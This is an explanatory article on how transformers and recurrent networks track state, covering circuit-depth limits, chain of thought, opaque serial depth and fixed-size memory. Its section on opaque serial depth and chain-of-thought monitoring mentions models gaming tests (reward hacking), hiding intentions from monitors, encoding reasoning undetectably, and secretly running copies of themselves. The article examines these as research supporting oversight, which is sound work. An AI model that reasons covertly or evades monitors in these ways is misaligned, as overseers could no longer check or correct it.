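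These machines can be broken down into counters that wrap around, like a clock, and memories that an event can reset. Tracking the meeting time in the emails could use both. Suppose one email moves the meeting an hour later, the next sets it to 4 p.m., and two more each move it half an hour later. Without working out the time after each email, a model can find the last one that set a time, ignore the changes before it, and add up the changes after it to get 5 p.m.

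Liu and colleagues show that two layers are enough to track a lift that stops at the top and bottom floors. Counting the button presses can give the wrong floor, because pressing "up" at the top does nothing. Instead, the network finds the last time the lift was at the top or bottom and counts the moves since then.

Permutations of five objects don't break down in this way. If they did, a fixed-depth circuit could solve them and TC0 would equal NC1.

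A shortcut can exist in theory without being usable in practice. In the general fixed-depth construction, the network's size grows enormously with the number of states. Liu and colleagues found that ordinary training produces shortcuts for a wide variety of small machines, but the trained networks did poorly on sequences longer than those in their training data.

### Two mechanisms that models learn

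Li and colleagues looked inside trained models to see which method they use. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations of either three or five objects, then trained GPT-2 and Pythia language models of various sizes to give the order of the objects after every permutation. Most experiments used a Pythia model with 160 million weights.

Li and colleagues ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first permutation. They then copied the activations for the opening part of one sequence into the other run, at a single layer, and checked whether the answer changed to match. The part they had to copy to change the answer grew exponentially with depth, as it would if the model composed permutations in pairs. If the model had followed the objects one permutation at a time, that part would have grown by a constant amount per layer. The researchers found no sign of such step-by-step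 tracking, and no model that solved the three-object problem in a fixed number of layers, although such a solution exists.

Each model learned one of two mechanisms. Some composed permutations in growing groups from the start. Others first computed parity, meaning whether the total number of swaps was even or odd, which attention can do in a few layers by counting. Parity halves the number of possible orders, from six to three for three cups and from 120 to 60 for five objects. These models then chose among the remaining orders by grouping. Their early layers contained heads that attended to exactly those permutations that change the parity.

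Parity is a useful hint, but the models that relied on it generalised worse. Every model was nearly perfect up to about the length of its training sequences and much less accurate on longer ones. In the parity models, parity stayed correct for longer than the order of the objects did, so the method for working out the rest of the order failed first. The models that composed groups from the start usually trained faster and stayed accurate on longer sequences.

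Which of the two mechanisms a model learned depended partly on chance, and the order of the training examples could be enough to decide it. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two, while Pythia models tended to learn grouping if they were pretrained on ordinary text and parity if they started from random weights. Li and colleagues could also make a model more likely to learn the parity method by first training it to predict parity alone.

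These tests rule out some methods more firmly than they confirm others, because another mechanism could produce the same results. The models were also small and trained only for this task. It is still unknown whether large models use the same mechanisms when they read a story or follow a program.

### Solutions that training misses

He and colleagues describe a task that a fixed-depth circuit can solve perfectly, but training small transformers did not find such a solution. The task combines rearrangements of four objects with a counter that wraps around after five, giving 60 possible answers. On sequences of 128 steps, transformers that had to answer without writing out intermediate steps got only one in four right. A model would get that score by working out the parts of the answer that depend only on counts and guessing among the four remaining possibilities.

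Large language models do worse still when the task is new to them. In one experiment, He and colleagues described an object with 60 possible orientations to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The prompt gave the starting orientation, a list of rotations, and the effect of each rotation from every orientation. When the models had to answer immediately, none scored above 3% on any sequence of 4 to 16 rotations, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

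A two-layer network trained for the task could track about eight rotations, so a lack of layers can't explain why the Qwen3 models failed at four. They had to read an unfamiliar table from the prompt and use each result to look up the next, in a single pass, which they had probably never learned to do. Writing out the intermediate orientations helped, but the models still made many mistakes.

### Putting, removing and moving objects

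Tang and colleagues gave stories in ordinary English to models with no special training for the task. Each story starts with objects in seven numbered boxes. Someone then adds objects, removes some, or moves them between boxes, and the model has to list what one box contains. If Box 1 starts with a peach, and someone puts in a watch and moves an apple there, the answer for Box 1 is the peach, the watch and the apple.

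Tang and colleagues found evidence that models gather the relevant events only when the question arrives. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of a 13-billion-weight CodeLlama model at the last position of the question. The classifiers could tell whether an object was in the box the question was about with almost 90% accuracy, where chance is 50%. When they had to identify which box each mentioned object was in, their accuracy stayed below 30%, where chance is about 12%. There was also no sign that the model worked through the events in order from layer to layer, since a box's contents before the last event were no easier to read in earlier layers than its final contents.

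The model uses much the same order labels for objects that someone puts into a box as for objects that were there from the start. But when someone removes an object, the model attaches a signal to it, which Tang and colleagues call a remove tag. The tag makes the model less likely to name that object in its answer. It marks the object as gone without specifying which box the object left.

In the original test, this made no difference, because each object was in only one box. Tang and colleagues predicted three situations in which it would, and wrote 300 stories for each. The table shows how often the model wrongly left an object out:

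| Situation | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The story removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 both contain a pill, and the story removes the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The story removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The first story is odd, and a reader might also wonder whether it contains a mistake. The other two are unambiguous. The larger model almost always got the returning peach right but still made many mistakes with the two pills.

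Erasing the remove tag in a single layer restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures in the first two situations, which is good evidence that the tag causes those failures. Erasing it helped with only 24% of CodeLlama's failures on the returning peach, where the model also has to work out which event came last. Llama failed on too few of these stories to judge the effect.

CodeLlama's activations also contained a signal that linked the removal to the correct box, but it weakened as the number of events in the story grew, and the model hardly used it. These models therefore seem to rely on a simple rule that works for most stories. Li and colleagues found more systematic methods, but their models had been trained on long sequences in which no simple rule works. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects in every event also matters. When the text says "the pill", the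 model can copy the word later without tracking where the pill is.

### The amount of training data

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) used over 200,000 training runs to measure how many training examples it would take to solve the problem. One of their tasks is to decide whether a sequence of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. They compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent networks, an LSTM (a widely used design from 1997) and a newer type called a dense state-space model.

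For each model, they searched for the smallest number of training sequences that let it solve new sequences of the same lengths. In one version, the model learned only from the final answer. In the other, it learned from the correct running result at every position. The lengths varied from 2 up to a maximum:

| Model and training signal | Up to 5 | Up to 10 | Up to 20 | Up to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
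| Transformer, final answer | 37 | 549 | not learned | not learned |
| LSTM, final answer | 16 | 21 | 64 | 54 |
| Dense state-space model, final answer | 6 | 27 | 38 | 70 |
| Transformer, every position | 27 | 313 | 2,000 | 11,700 |
| LSTM, every position | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Dense state-space model, every position | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A recurrent network trained to output the running result at every position can learn the rule from one or two long sequences. It has to update its state the same way at every step, so each position is another example of the same update. A transformer needs more data as the sequences get longer, because it can compute the state from scratch at each position, with a different method for each length.

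To test whether the transformer did this, Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the data needed to train one model on all lengths with the total needed to train a separate model for each length. The task was adding sequences of up to ten numbers, with sums that wrap around at five. If a model uses one method for every length, training a single model should take much less data. This was true for recurrent networks, as long as they didn't have to write out all their running results at the end. For transformers, the two amounts were similar at best. When the transformers wrote out the running results after the input, the separate models together needed only 28% of the data that the single model needed, so learning several lengths at once made the task harder.

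Transformers otherwise learned most efficiently when they wrote out those results. Recurrent networks were bad at it because they had to remember the whole sequence before they started writing, though neither design was better at everything.

The networks in this study were small and started from random weights, and the tasks were artificial. A large model trained on a lot of code and text may already have learned some useful methods. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that the growing need for data could help explain context rot. That is plausible for questions that require tracking, but they did not test it on ordinary long texts.

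### Sequences longer than those in training

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested length generalisation, a model's ability to handle inputs longer than any it trained on, using sequences twice as long as the longest in training. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the transformers scored between 0 and 0.04 in every version of the task, even where they had mastered the training lengths. The recurrent networks that had learned from the running result at every position scored 1 or close to it in most cases.

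Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. They turned permutations into code whose printed output sometimes reveals the state, and transformers still failed where suitable recurrent networks succeeded.

Transformers do generalise to longer inputs on some tasks, and Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) asked in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* how long the training sequences must be for this to happen. Their proof compares two idealised transformers, one that represents the correct solution and one that training produced. Suppose both give the same answers on all short inputs. For any long input, the proof constructs a short one on which each transformer behaves almost the same as on the long one. Since the two agree on the short input, they must nearly agree on the long one.

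A simple case shows why such a short input can exist. If a layer averages the values of all the tokens it attends to, only the proportion of each token matters, so a text with 600 ones and 400 zeros has the same effect as one with 6 ones and 4 zeros. The required training length grows with the size of the vocabulary, the size of the model's weights and the desired accuracy. For a transformer with one layer, one term in the bound grows with the sixth power of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary makes that term 64 times as large. Such bounds are too loose to give a practical training length, but they show which properties of a task make it harder.

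The guarantee covers only tasks that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve at every length. If the conjecture about TC0 and NC1 is correct, the guarantee probably doesn't cover tracking five objects. Results also vary on simpler tasks. Izzo and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers learned to copy strings longer than any in training when no token appeared twice, but failed when tokens repeated. Repeated tokens probably give the model several matching positions when it looks for the next token to copy.

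### The state moves into deeper layers

Mozer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to where in the network the state ends up. Suppose layer 5 computes the state after the first event. To update it for the second event, a layer must combine that result with new information. A layer can read only what the layers below it have produced, so the new state appears in layer 6 at the earliest. Each event pushes the state up at least one layer, so a 32-layer model would run out of layers after at most 28 events.

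Errors can occur long before that, because later tokens can't use the state in their own early layers. In one conversation, a user tells Gemini 2.5 Flash that Fred took the day off, got out his fishing pole and drove to the bank. Asked whether Fred should wear boots or sandals, the model advises against sandals at a river bank. The user then asks whether Fred is likely to find an ATM at this bank, and the model replies that he is highly likely to.

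Mozer and colleagues take their explanation from an earlier study of Gemma 2 9B. At the word "bank", the early layers contain a mixture of both meanings, and only deeper layers settle on the river. When the model processes the question about the ATM, its early layers have access only to the mixed representation, and "ATM" suggests the financial meaning.

The example doesn't clearly illustrate the mechanism, because the model's first answer mentioned a river bank. Those words were in the token history when the second question arrived, and every layer could have used them. The mistake may be closer to the one in the number-guessing game, where Gemini 3 overlooked its own secret number. Mozer and colleagues also note that Gemini sometimes answered correctly and that newer models make this mistake much less often.

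The main objection to the depth argument is that a model does not have to compute every intermediate state. If it combines events in pairs, the number of layers it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of events, and for counters and resets it need not grow at all. Mozer and colleagues accept this and add that a state often has separate parts. If a story follows two people around a city, a model can update each person's location independently, so an event that affects one doesn't add to the chain of steps for the other.

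Mozer and colleagues respond that proofs about a logarithmic number of layers show only that a solution can be built, and they doubt that models will find such solutions in general. Li and colleagues found that small models can learn one, at least up to the length of their training sequences, but the failures with boxes and on longer sequences suggest that the doubt is justified. Mozer and colleagues prefer recurrent connections that carry a state from deep layers back to shallow ones. An ordinary transformer can do this only by writing the state out as a token, which every layer can use in the next pass.

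## Writing intermediate results into the history

Writing a state out as a token keeps it from ending up in ever deeper layers. The model computes a result, writes it down, and starts again from the first layer with that result in its input. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

A chain of thought acts as memory by keeping results for later steps. It also adds computation, because the model runs another forward pass for each token. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can send information through up to 3,200 layers in sequence.

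### The cups puzzle with written steps

In the cups puzzle, a model can write the order after each swap: BAC, BCA, CBA and ABC. To write each one, it looks up the previous order and the next swap in the puzzle, then applies the swap. The number of orders it has already written shows which swap comes next. If each order is a single token, every step takes one pass and uses the same few layers, however many swaps came before it.

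A model that composes 100 swaps in pairs within one pass needs seven rounds, while writing out the order after each swap takes 100 passes. But writing out each order requires the model to learn only one rule, and it works at any length.

He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write the running result after every permutation. These models solved sequences of every length they tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these results before the model gave its answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that learned to write fewer results than there were permutations did not solve the task.

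To write a state into the history, a model has to encode it as tokens. Three cups have only six possible orders, so one token is enough, but a chess position takes dozens. A model can write out the whole position after every move, or it can write only the move and work out the position from all the moves so far. Proofs about chain of thought use both methods.

### What a transformer can compute with a chain

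*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the copying method on arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, with numbers that wrap around at a prime such as 11. Each written step carries out one operation and copies the rest. For example, when the prime is 11, (2 + 3) × (4 − 1) becomes 5 × (4 − 1), then 5 × 3, then 4, because 15 wraps around to 4.

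They proved that five layers with five heads each are enough to write step-by-step solutions, however long the expressions are. For linear equations, four layers are enough. If the model has to answer immediately, no fixed number of layers is enough for all lengths, unless the vectors grow faster than any power of the input length. This limit depends on the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

Feng and colleagues also trained transformers on these two tasks and two others. Accuracy mostly stayed below 60% when the models answered directly. Models trained on written solutions learned all four tasks and did well on longer inputs. The researchers proved that a recurrent network of constant size can't write the same solutions, presumably because it would have to hold the whole expression in its state to copy it.

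In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) took the other approach and had the model write only what changes. Their transformer simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine and never writes out the tape. As *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) outlines, it adds up all the earlier movements to find the machine's current place on the tape. It can then look up what the machine last wrote there.

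Attention complicates this because it returns averages. If the movements add up to 3, the average is 0.3 after 10 tokens and 0.15 after 20, so the same place gets two different numbers. The proof pairs each average with 1 divided by the number of tokens, which gives (0.3, 0.1) and (0.15, 0.05). These vectors point in the same direction, so they become identical once the model scales them to the same length, and a query can then match the right key.

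The number of written steps determines what the model can solve. For an input of n tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal found:

| Written steps | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| Proportional to log n | at most those that a computer can solve with about log n bits of memory |
| Proportional to n | every regular language, including tracking five shuffled objects |
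| Any fixed power of n | exactly those that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is a fixed power of n |

They could not find a concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved that this many steps doesn't help at all if the model's numbers have a fixed precision. They also proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that can write T steps can compute anything a circuit of T gates can. At each step, the model can compute the output of one gate from the outputs it has already written.

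*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) shows that some problems need a chain of thought whose length grows at least roughly in proportion to the input. These include parity, multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph. The proof covers transformers whose heads attend only to the highest-scoring position. Ordinary heads can average over many positions, so an ordinary transformer can compute parity by counting, without writing any intermediate results.

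Most of these proofs show that suitable weights exist, which doesn't mean training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal's result also assumes idealised attention and a slightly modified normalisation step.

### Erasing and shuffling the chain

For tasks that a fixed-depth circuit can't solve, He and colleagues proved that a chain's benefit can't come merely from giving the model more tokens to work with. If filler or a restatement of the question replaces the chain, the model's answer depends only on a fixed number of passes, which together still form a circuit of fixed depth. However the model is trained, its accuracy therefore can't exceed the task's ceiling for such circuits, which for permutations of five objects is practically chance.

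In open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, erasing the chain of thought lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, and MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. Shuffling the chain's sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the chain. When the models could read only the beginning of their chain, their accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

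These results show that the models used what they had written, but not that the problems require writing. We don't know how well a model could do on competition maths without writing out steps, and a model that learned to reason in writing has had little practice at answering without it.

### Opaque serial depth

Developers and safety researchers read chains of thought to check on models. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) note in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* that some misbehaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in a test to get a good score, often shows up only in the chain of thought. This check is more reliable if models can't do difficult reasoning without writing it out.

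Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a measure of how much reasoning a model can do outside its text. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable result. They calculate it by breaking the model into a circuit of simple operations on at most two numbers, marking the outputs that people can read, such as tokens, and finding the longest path between these outputs.

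Adding up four numbers takes two rounds, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. A neuron with four inputs has a depth of 4 because it needs one round of multiplication, two of addition and one nonlinear function. Adding up a million numbers takes 20 rounds. The formal definition of depth uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is practically impossible, so researchers calculate the depth of one they can construct, which gives an upper bound.

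For a transformer with L layers, T tokens and vectors of D numbers, the depth grows in proportion to

L (log T + log D)

because each layer adds up numbers across the tokens and across the entries of the vectors. For a recurrent network it can grow in proportion to

(L + T) log D

because the hidden state carries information from token to token without making it readable. With 32 layers, a million tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the first formula gives about 1,000 and the second about 12 million. Both leave out constant factors, so only the difference in scale is meaningful.

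Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models:

| Model | Bound for T tokens | At the longest history |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the history adds 20 operations to the bound for the largest model, so longer histories barely increase what a transformer can do in one pass.

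The researchers published a program to calculate the bounds automatically, and its results for these models are about 28% higher. Some of its other results are hard to reconcile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got a low depth of 4,096 for an experimental mixture-of-experts model and concluded that this design probably reduces depth. Engels and colleagues used the same program on Gemma 4 and got 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion weights, but only 13,750 for an ordinary model with 31 billion. The difference may arise partly because the experimental model had 28 layers and a history of only 512 tokens, and the bounds may also be looser for some designs.

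### A rule for what counts as readable

The measure depends heavily on which results count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a specific rule. An output counts as readable under three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
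- It consists only of tokens that got their meaning from that training, with no invented tokens or raw vectors.
- Developers have not changed the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

The rule lets a developer calculate the depth from the design and training plan, before training the model. For a standard transformer with history length S and vectors of d numbers, it is roughly

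L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

For a model with 32 layers, 4,096 numbers and a million tokens, this gives 2,720. This is lower than the figure from Brown-Cohen and colleagues for the same model, because the circuits here allow more powerful operations.

Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with a written chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have given models more serial computation mainly by letting them write more. One of the outliers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has a high measured depth only because it contains a long series of very small calculations, which the researchers consider a flaw in their definition of depth.

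Outsiders have to rely on what companies disclose about closed models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a chain of thought that is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier OpenAI models. The company's chief scientist responded to concerns by saying that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues find it plausible that Astra is two or three times as deep as the models just before it, but the cause of the change in its reasoning is unclear.

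The rule covers only the design, so a model's depth stays the same even if training gradually turns its written reasoning into shorthand that nobody can understand. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because nobody can predict before training whether such shorthand will develop.

### What models can do without writing

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build on the claim that models have to think out loud to do hard tasks, but an upper bound on depth can't establish this for any particular task. The bound for Gemma 3 27B rules out computations with more than 11,662 sequential operations, but nobody knows how many operations it takes to plan a fraud or hide a bug in a program. The limits on state tracking are also loose, since by Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 formula, 80 layers are enough for hundreds of thousands of symbols.

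In practice, models do much less in one pass. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) asked models to look up several numbers by their keys and give the sum immediately. Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reach 80% accuracy with more than six numbers. Looking up and adding are both easy to do in parallel, so a lack of layers can't explain why the models failed with so few numbers. They had probably never learned to do this in a single pass.

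Newer models are better at combining facts without writing out intermediate results, but progress is uneven. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts and found that they could not combine two of them without writing out the intermediate result, although they sometimes succeeded if one of the facts was real. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested real facts with questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-fact questions and 34% of three-fact questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5.

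Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated how long a person would take to solve the maths problems that a model can answer immediately. Opus 4.5 got half of the problems right when they would take a person 3.5 minutes, and this time had been doubling about every nine months. If the trend has continued, it is around nine minutes for the best models in December 2026. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times, so the trend is more reliable than the exact number of minutes.

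### Filler tokens

Models can also benefit from text that contains no reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt required models to answer maths problems immediately, but first repeated the problem several times or added a row of numbers ("1 2 3 …"). One set consisted of 600 arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

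| Model | Problem once | Problem ten times | Problem and numbers up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 59.8 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 68.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 14.3 |

On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% with either method. Earlier research had found no such benefit in models from before 2024.

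Each filler token gives the model another position at which to compute. One position could work out 3 × 4 while another works out 5 × 6, and the last position can collect both results. The model still has to add the two products in a later layer. The filler text is the same whatever the model computes, so it can't carry a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. Filler therefore adds parallel work but no serial work. This agrees with the theorem of He and colleagues, because filler can improve a model that is below a task's ceiling but can't raise it above that ceiling.

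Greenblatt notes that the gains may come only from arithmetic, even on word problems, since many of these also involve calculations.

### Differences between the written reasoning and the real reasoning

Even when a task requires a chain of thought, the chain may not accurately show the model's reasoning. The theorems of He and colleagues also apply to chains that no person could understand. A model could in principle use ordinary sentences as a code, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer could do this undetectably.

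The evidence so far suggests that models mostly use the ordinary meaning of what they write. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite tests in which models that needed the chain of thought to do a task struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor. Sheffield and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a base model on a finished model's reasoning. The base model did about as well when trained on a paraphrase of that reasoning, so the useful information was probably in the meaning rather than the exact wording.

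*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested whether models have settled their reasoning before they write it. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the next eight tokens of a reasoning chain from the model's activations. The classifiers could generally predict little of the upcoming reasoning, except in tasks with a regular pattern, such as parity. This fits the view that models work out much of their reasoning as they write, although a simple classifier can miss information that the model can use.

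Monitoring is weaker for short decisions. Sheffield and colleagues expect a model to need a lot of serial reasoning for a complex plan, such as secretly running a copy of itself, but they acknowledge that it could do some harmful things without much of it.

### Latent thoughts

Some designs replace the written chain with vectors, which researchers call continuous or latent thoughts. In one of them, COCONUT, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer as the next input instead of converting it into a token.

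Passing on a vector instead of a token lets the model carry much more information from one step to the next. A token carries only about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers has room for 65,536. A vector can also represent several possible continuations at once, instead of committing the model to one as a token does. And because no step involves a random choice, the training signal can flow back through the whole series of thoughts. But Sheffield and colleagues consider it an open question whether such designs will outperform written reasoning at large scale.

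The disadvantage is that nobody can read the thoughts directly. If they count as unreadable, the opaque serial depth is the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of thoughts, so 1,000 thoughts make it 1,000 times as large. Chains of invented tokens with no meaning in any human language increase it in the same way. Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before writing a token, increase it less, because their depth grows only with the number of loops.

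Latent states can turn out to be readable, as Engels and colleagues found with DiffusionGemma, a Google model that writes a whole block of text at once. It starts from random tokens and revises all of them in up to 48 steps. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, an average of the vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If these averages are unreadable, DiffusionGemma's depth is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the Gemma 4 model it was adapted from. If they are readable, it is only 1.1 times as deep. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 steps, which reduces the depth in the unreadable case by about two thirds.

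To find out which is right, Engels and colleagues limited each average to tokens with a probability of at least 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, maths and science. The remaining tokens were mostly guesses at the final text, for the same position or a nearby one. Monitors could extract about as much information from DiffusionGemma's reasoning as from Gemma 4's.

This result probably won't carry over to every latent design. DiffusionGemma's vectors stay close to words because it builds them from the vectors of real tokens, which COCONUT does not do. Even with DiffusionGemma, reading each step doesn't fully explain how the model reached its answer, because the model can revise any word at any step and later words can influence earlier ones.

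## Networks that keep a fixed-size state

A chain of thought gives a model more steps, but every result it writes makes the token history longer. A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size state instead, so processing the millionth token takes no more time or memory than processing the tenth. Many newer recurrent networks also use a simpler update that can be computed in parallel during training.

### Linear attention

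In ordinary attention, the weight of an earlier token j is proportional to e^(q · k_j / √d), where q is the current query and k_j is the token's key. The model can't calculate the exponential until it has both vectors, so it has to keep every key for later queries.

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, replaced the exponential with the dot product φ(q) · φ(k_j), where φ is a simple function that makes every entry of a vector positive. The output at position i is then

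output_i = Σ_j (φ(q_i) · φ(k_j)) v_j / Σ_j φ(q_i) · φ(k_j)

with both sums running over all tokens up to i. The query is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sums:

output_i = φ(q_i)ᵀ S_i / φ(q_i)ᵀ z_i

Here S_i is the sum of the matrices φ(k_j) v_jᵀ, which contain every entry of φ(k_j) multiplied by every entry of v_j, and z_i is the sum of the vectors φ(k_j). Neither depends on the query, so the network can add up the tokens as they arrive:

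S_i = S_(i−1) + φ(k_i) v_iᵀ
z_i = z_(i−1) + φ(k_i)

Suppose φ turns the key of "chicken" into (3, 1) and the key of "road" into (1, 3), and the two tokens' values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After "chicken", the rows of S are (3, 0) and (1, 0). "Road" adds (0, 1) and (0, 3), so the rows become (3, 1) and (1, 3), and z is (4, 4). If φ turns a later query into (3, 1), the output is (10, 6) divided by 16, or about (0.63, 0.38). Comparing the query with each key separately would give the same weights, but the network no longer stores the separate keys. A thousand more tokens would change the numbers in S but not its size.

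The weights are also less sharp. Ordinary attention with the same vectors would give "chicken" 94% of the weight instead of 63%. No φ of finite size can reproduce softmax exactly, so linear attention is a different operation from ordinary attention. When Katharopoulos and colleagues tested it on image generation and speech recognition, its quality was similar to that of ordinary attention, and it generated very long sequences up to 4,000 times as fast.

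### State-space models

State-space models are another family of recurrent networks. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give their general update as

h_i = A_i h_(i−1) + B_i x_i

where h is the state and x is the input. The matrix A determines what happens to the old state, and B determines what the new token adds. In an early design called S4, A is the same for every token. If A multiplies a number in the state by 0.99 each time, 37% of it is left after 100 tokens. In Mamba, a widely used design from 2023, A depends on the token, so the network can keep a fact for a long time or clear part of its state when the topic changes. Linear attention has the same form, with an A that leaves the old state as it is.

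Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, and this update does not. As a result, two updates combine into a single update of the same form:

h_2 = (A_2 A_1) h_0 + (A_2 B_1 x_1 + B_2 x_2)

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, as with the swaps in the cups puzzle. A training text of 1,000 tokens takes about ten rounds of combining instead of 1,000 steps in sequence.

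Bendi-Ouis and Hinaut keep softmax attention but apply it to a fixed number of memory units instead of to the tokens. Among the models they compared, their network ranked first in classifying time series and detecting anomalies, and last in long-term forecasting. They did not test it on language.

### How many tokens fit into a state

A state with b bits can take 2^b different values. Suppose a network reads a random text and then has to write it out from memory. Its output depends only on its state at the end of the text, so if two texts lead to the same state, it will get at least one of them wrong.

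A token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so 1,000 of them carry about 15,610. A network with a state of 15,600 bits, which is only slightly too small, can copy at most about one in 800 such texts correctly, however many weights it has and however long it trains. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove in *Repeat After Me* that a limit of this kind applies to every network with a fixed-size state.

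Many current models are far from this limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose recurrent layers each hold about 553,000 16-bit numbers. By this count, one layer has room for more than 560,000 random tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable, so it takes fewer bits. But a network with room for a text may not learn to store it in a usable form, and finding out whether it does takes experiments.

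### Copying and recall

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million weights each to copy strings of random letters. With strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they copied them perfectly. As test strings grew longer than that, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' accuracy fell gradually. One transformer, in which some heads could attend only to the most recent tokens, still copied 1,000 letters almost perfectly.

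In a further experiment, the networks had to find a key, a short sequence of letters, in a longer text and output what came after it. When the key came after the text, the recurrent networks did poorly on texts longer than the training texts, since they had to store everything in case it was needed. When the key came first, they could ignore whatever didn't match, and they generalised perfectly to longer texts.

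Jelassi and colleagues also compared pretrained Mamba language models with Pythia transformers trained on the same data. Mamba was slightly better at predicting ordinary text. But when the prompt contained a phone book with at least 70 entries and a name to look up, the smallest transformer, with 410 million weights, beat the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion. The largest Mamba also failed completely at copying 300 tokens of shuffled words, although Jelassi and colleagues note that the large Mamba models had enough bits to store the texts.

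In *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the state. Their networks read pairs such as "A 4 B 3 C 6" and then had to give the number for each letter. Within each design, a larger state almost always meant better recall, and Arora and colleagues prove that perfect recall requires a state that grows in proportion to the length of the text. Recall also differed between designs with states of the same size, and Mamba recalled the most for its state size among the existing designs.

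Their own design, Based, combines linear attention over the whole text with ordinary attention over a window of about 64 recent tokens. They trained three language models with about 1.3 billion weights on the same 10 billion tokens:

| | Transformer | Based | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (prediction error, lower is better) | 7.26 | 7.43 | 7.48 |
| Finding information in documents, FDA test | 73.2 | 24.4 | 12.9 |
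| Finding information in documents, SWDE test | 42.0 | 30.8 | 25.9 |
| Reading comprehension | 36.2 | 30.5 | 28.2 |
| Common-sense questions | 47.6 | 46.7 | 46.8 |
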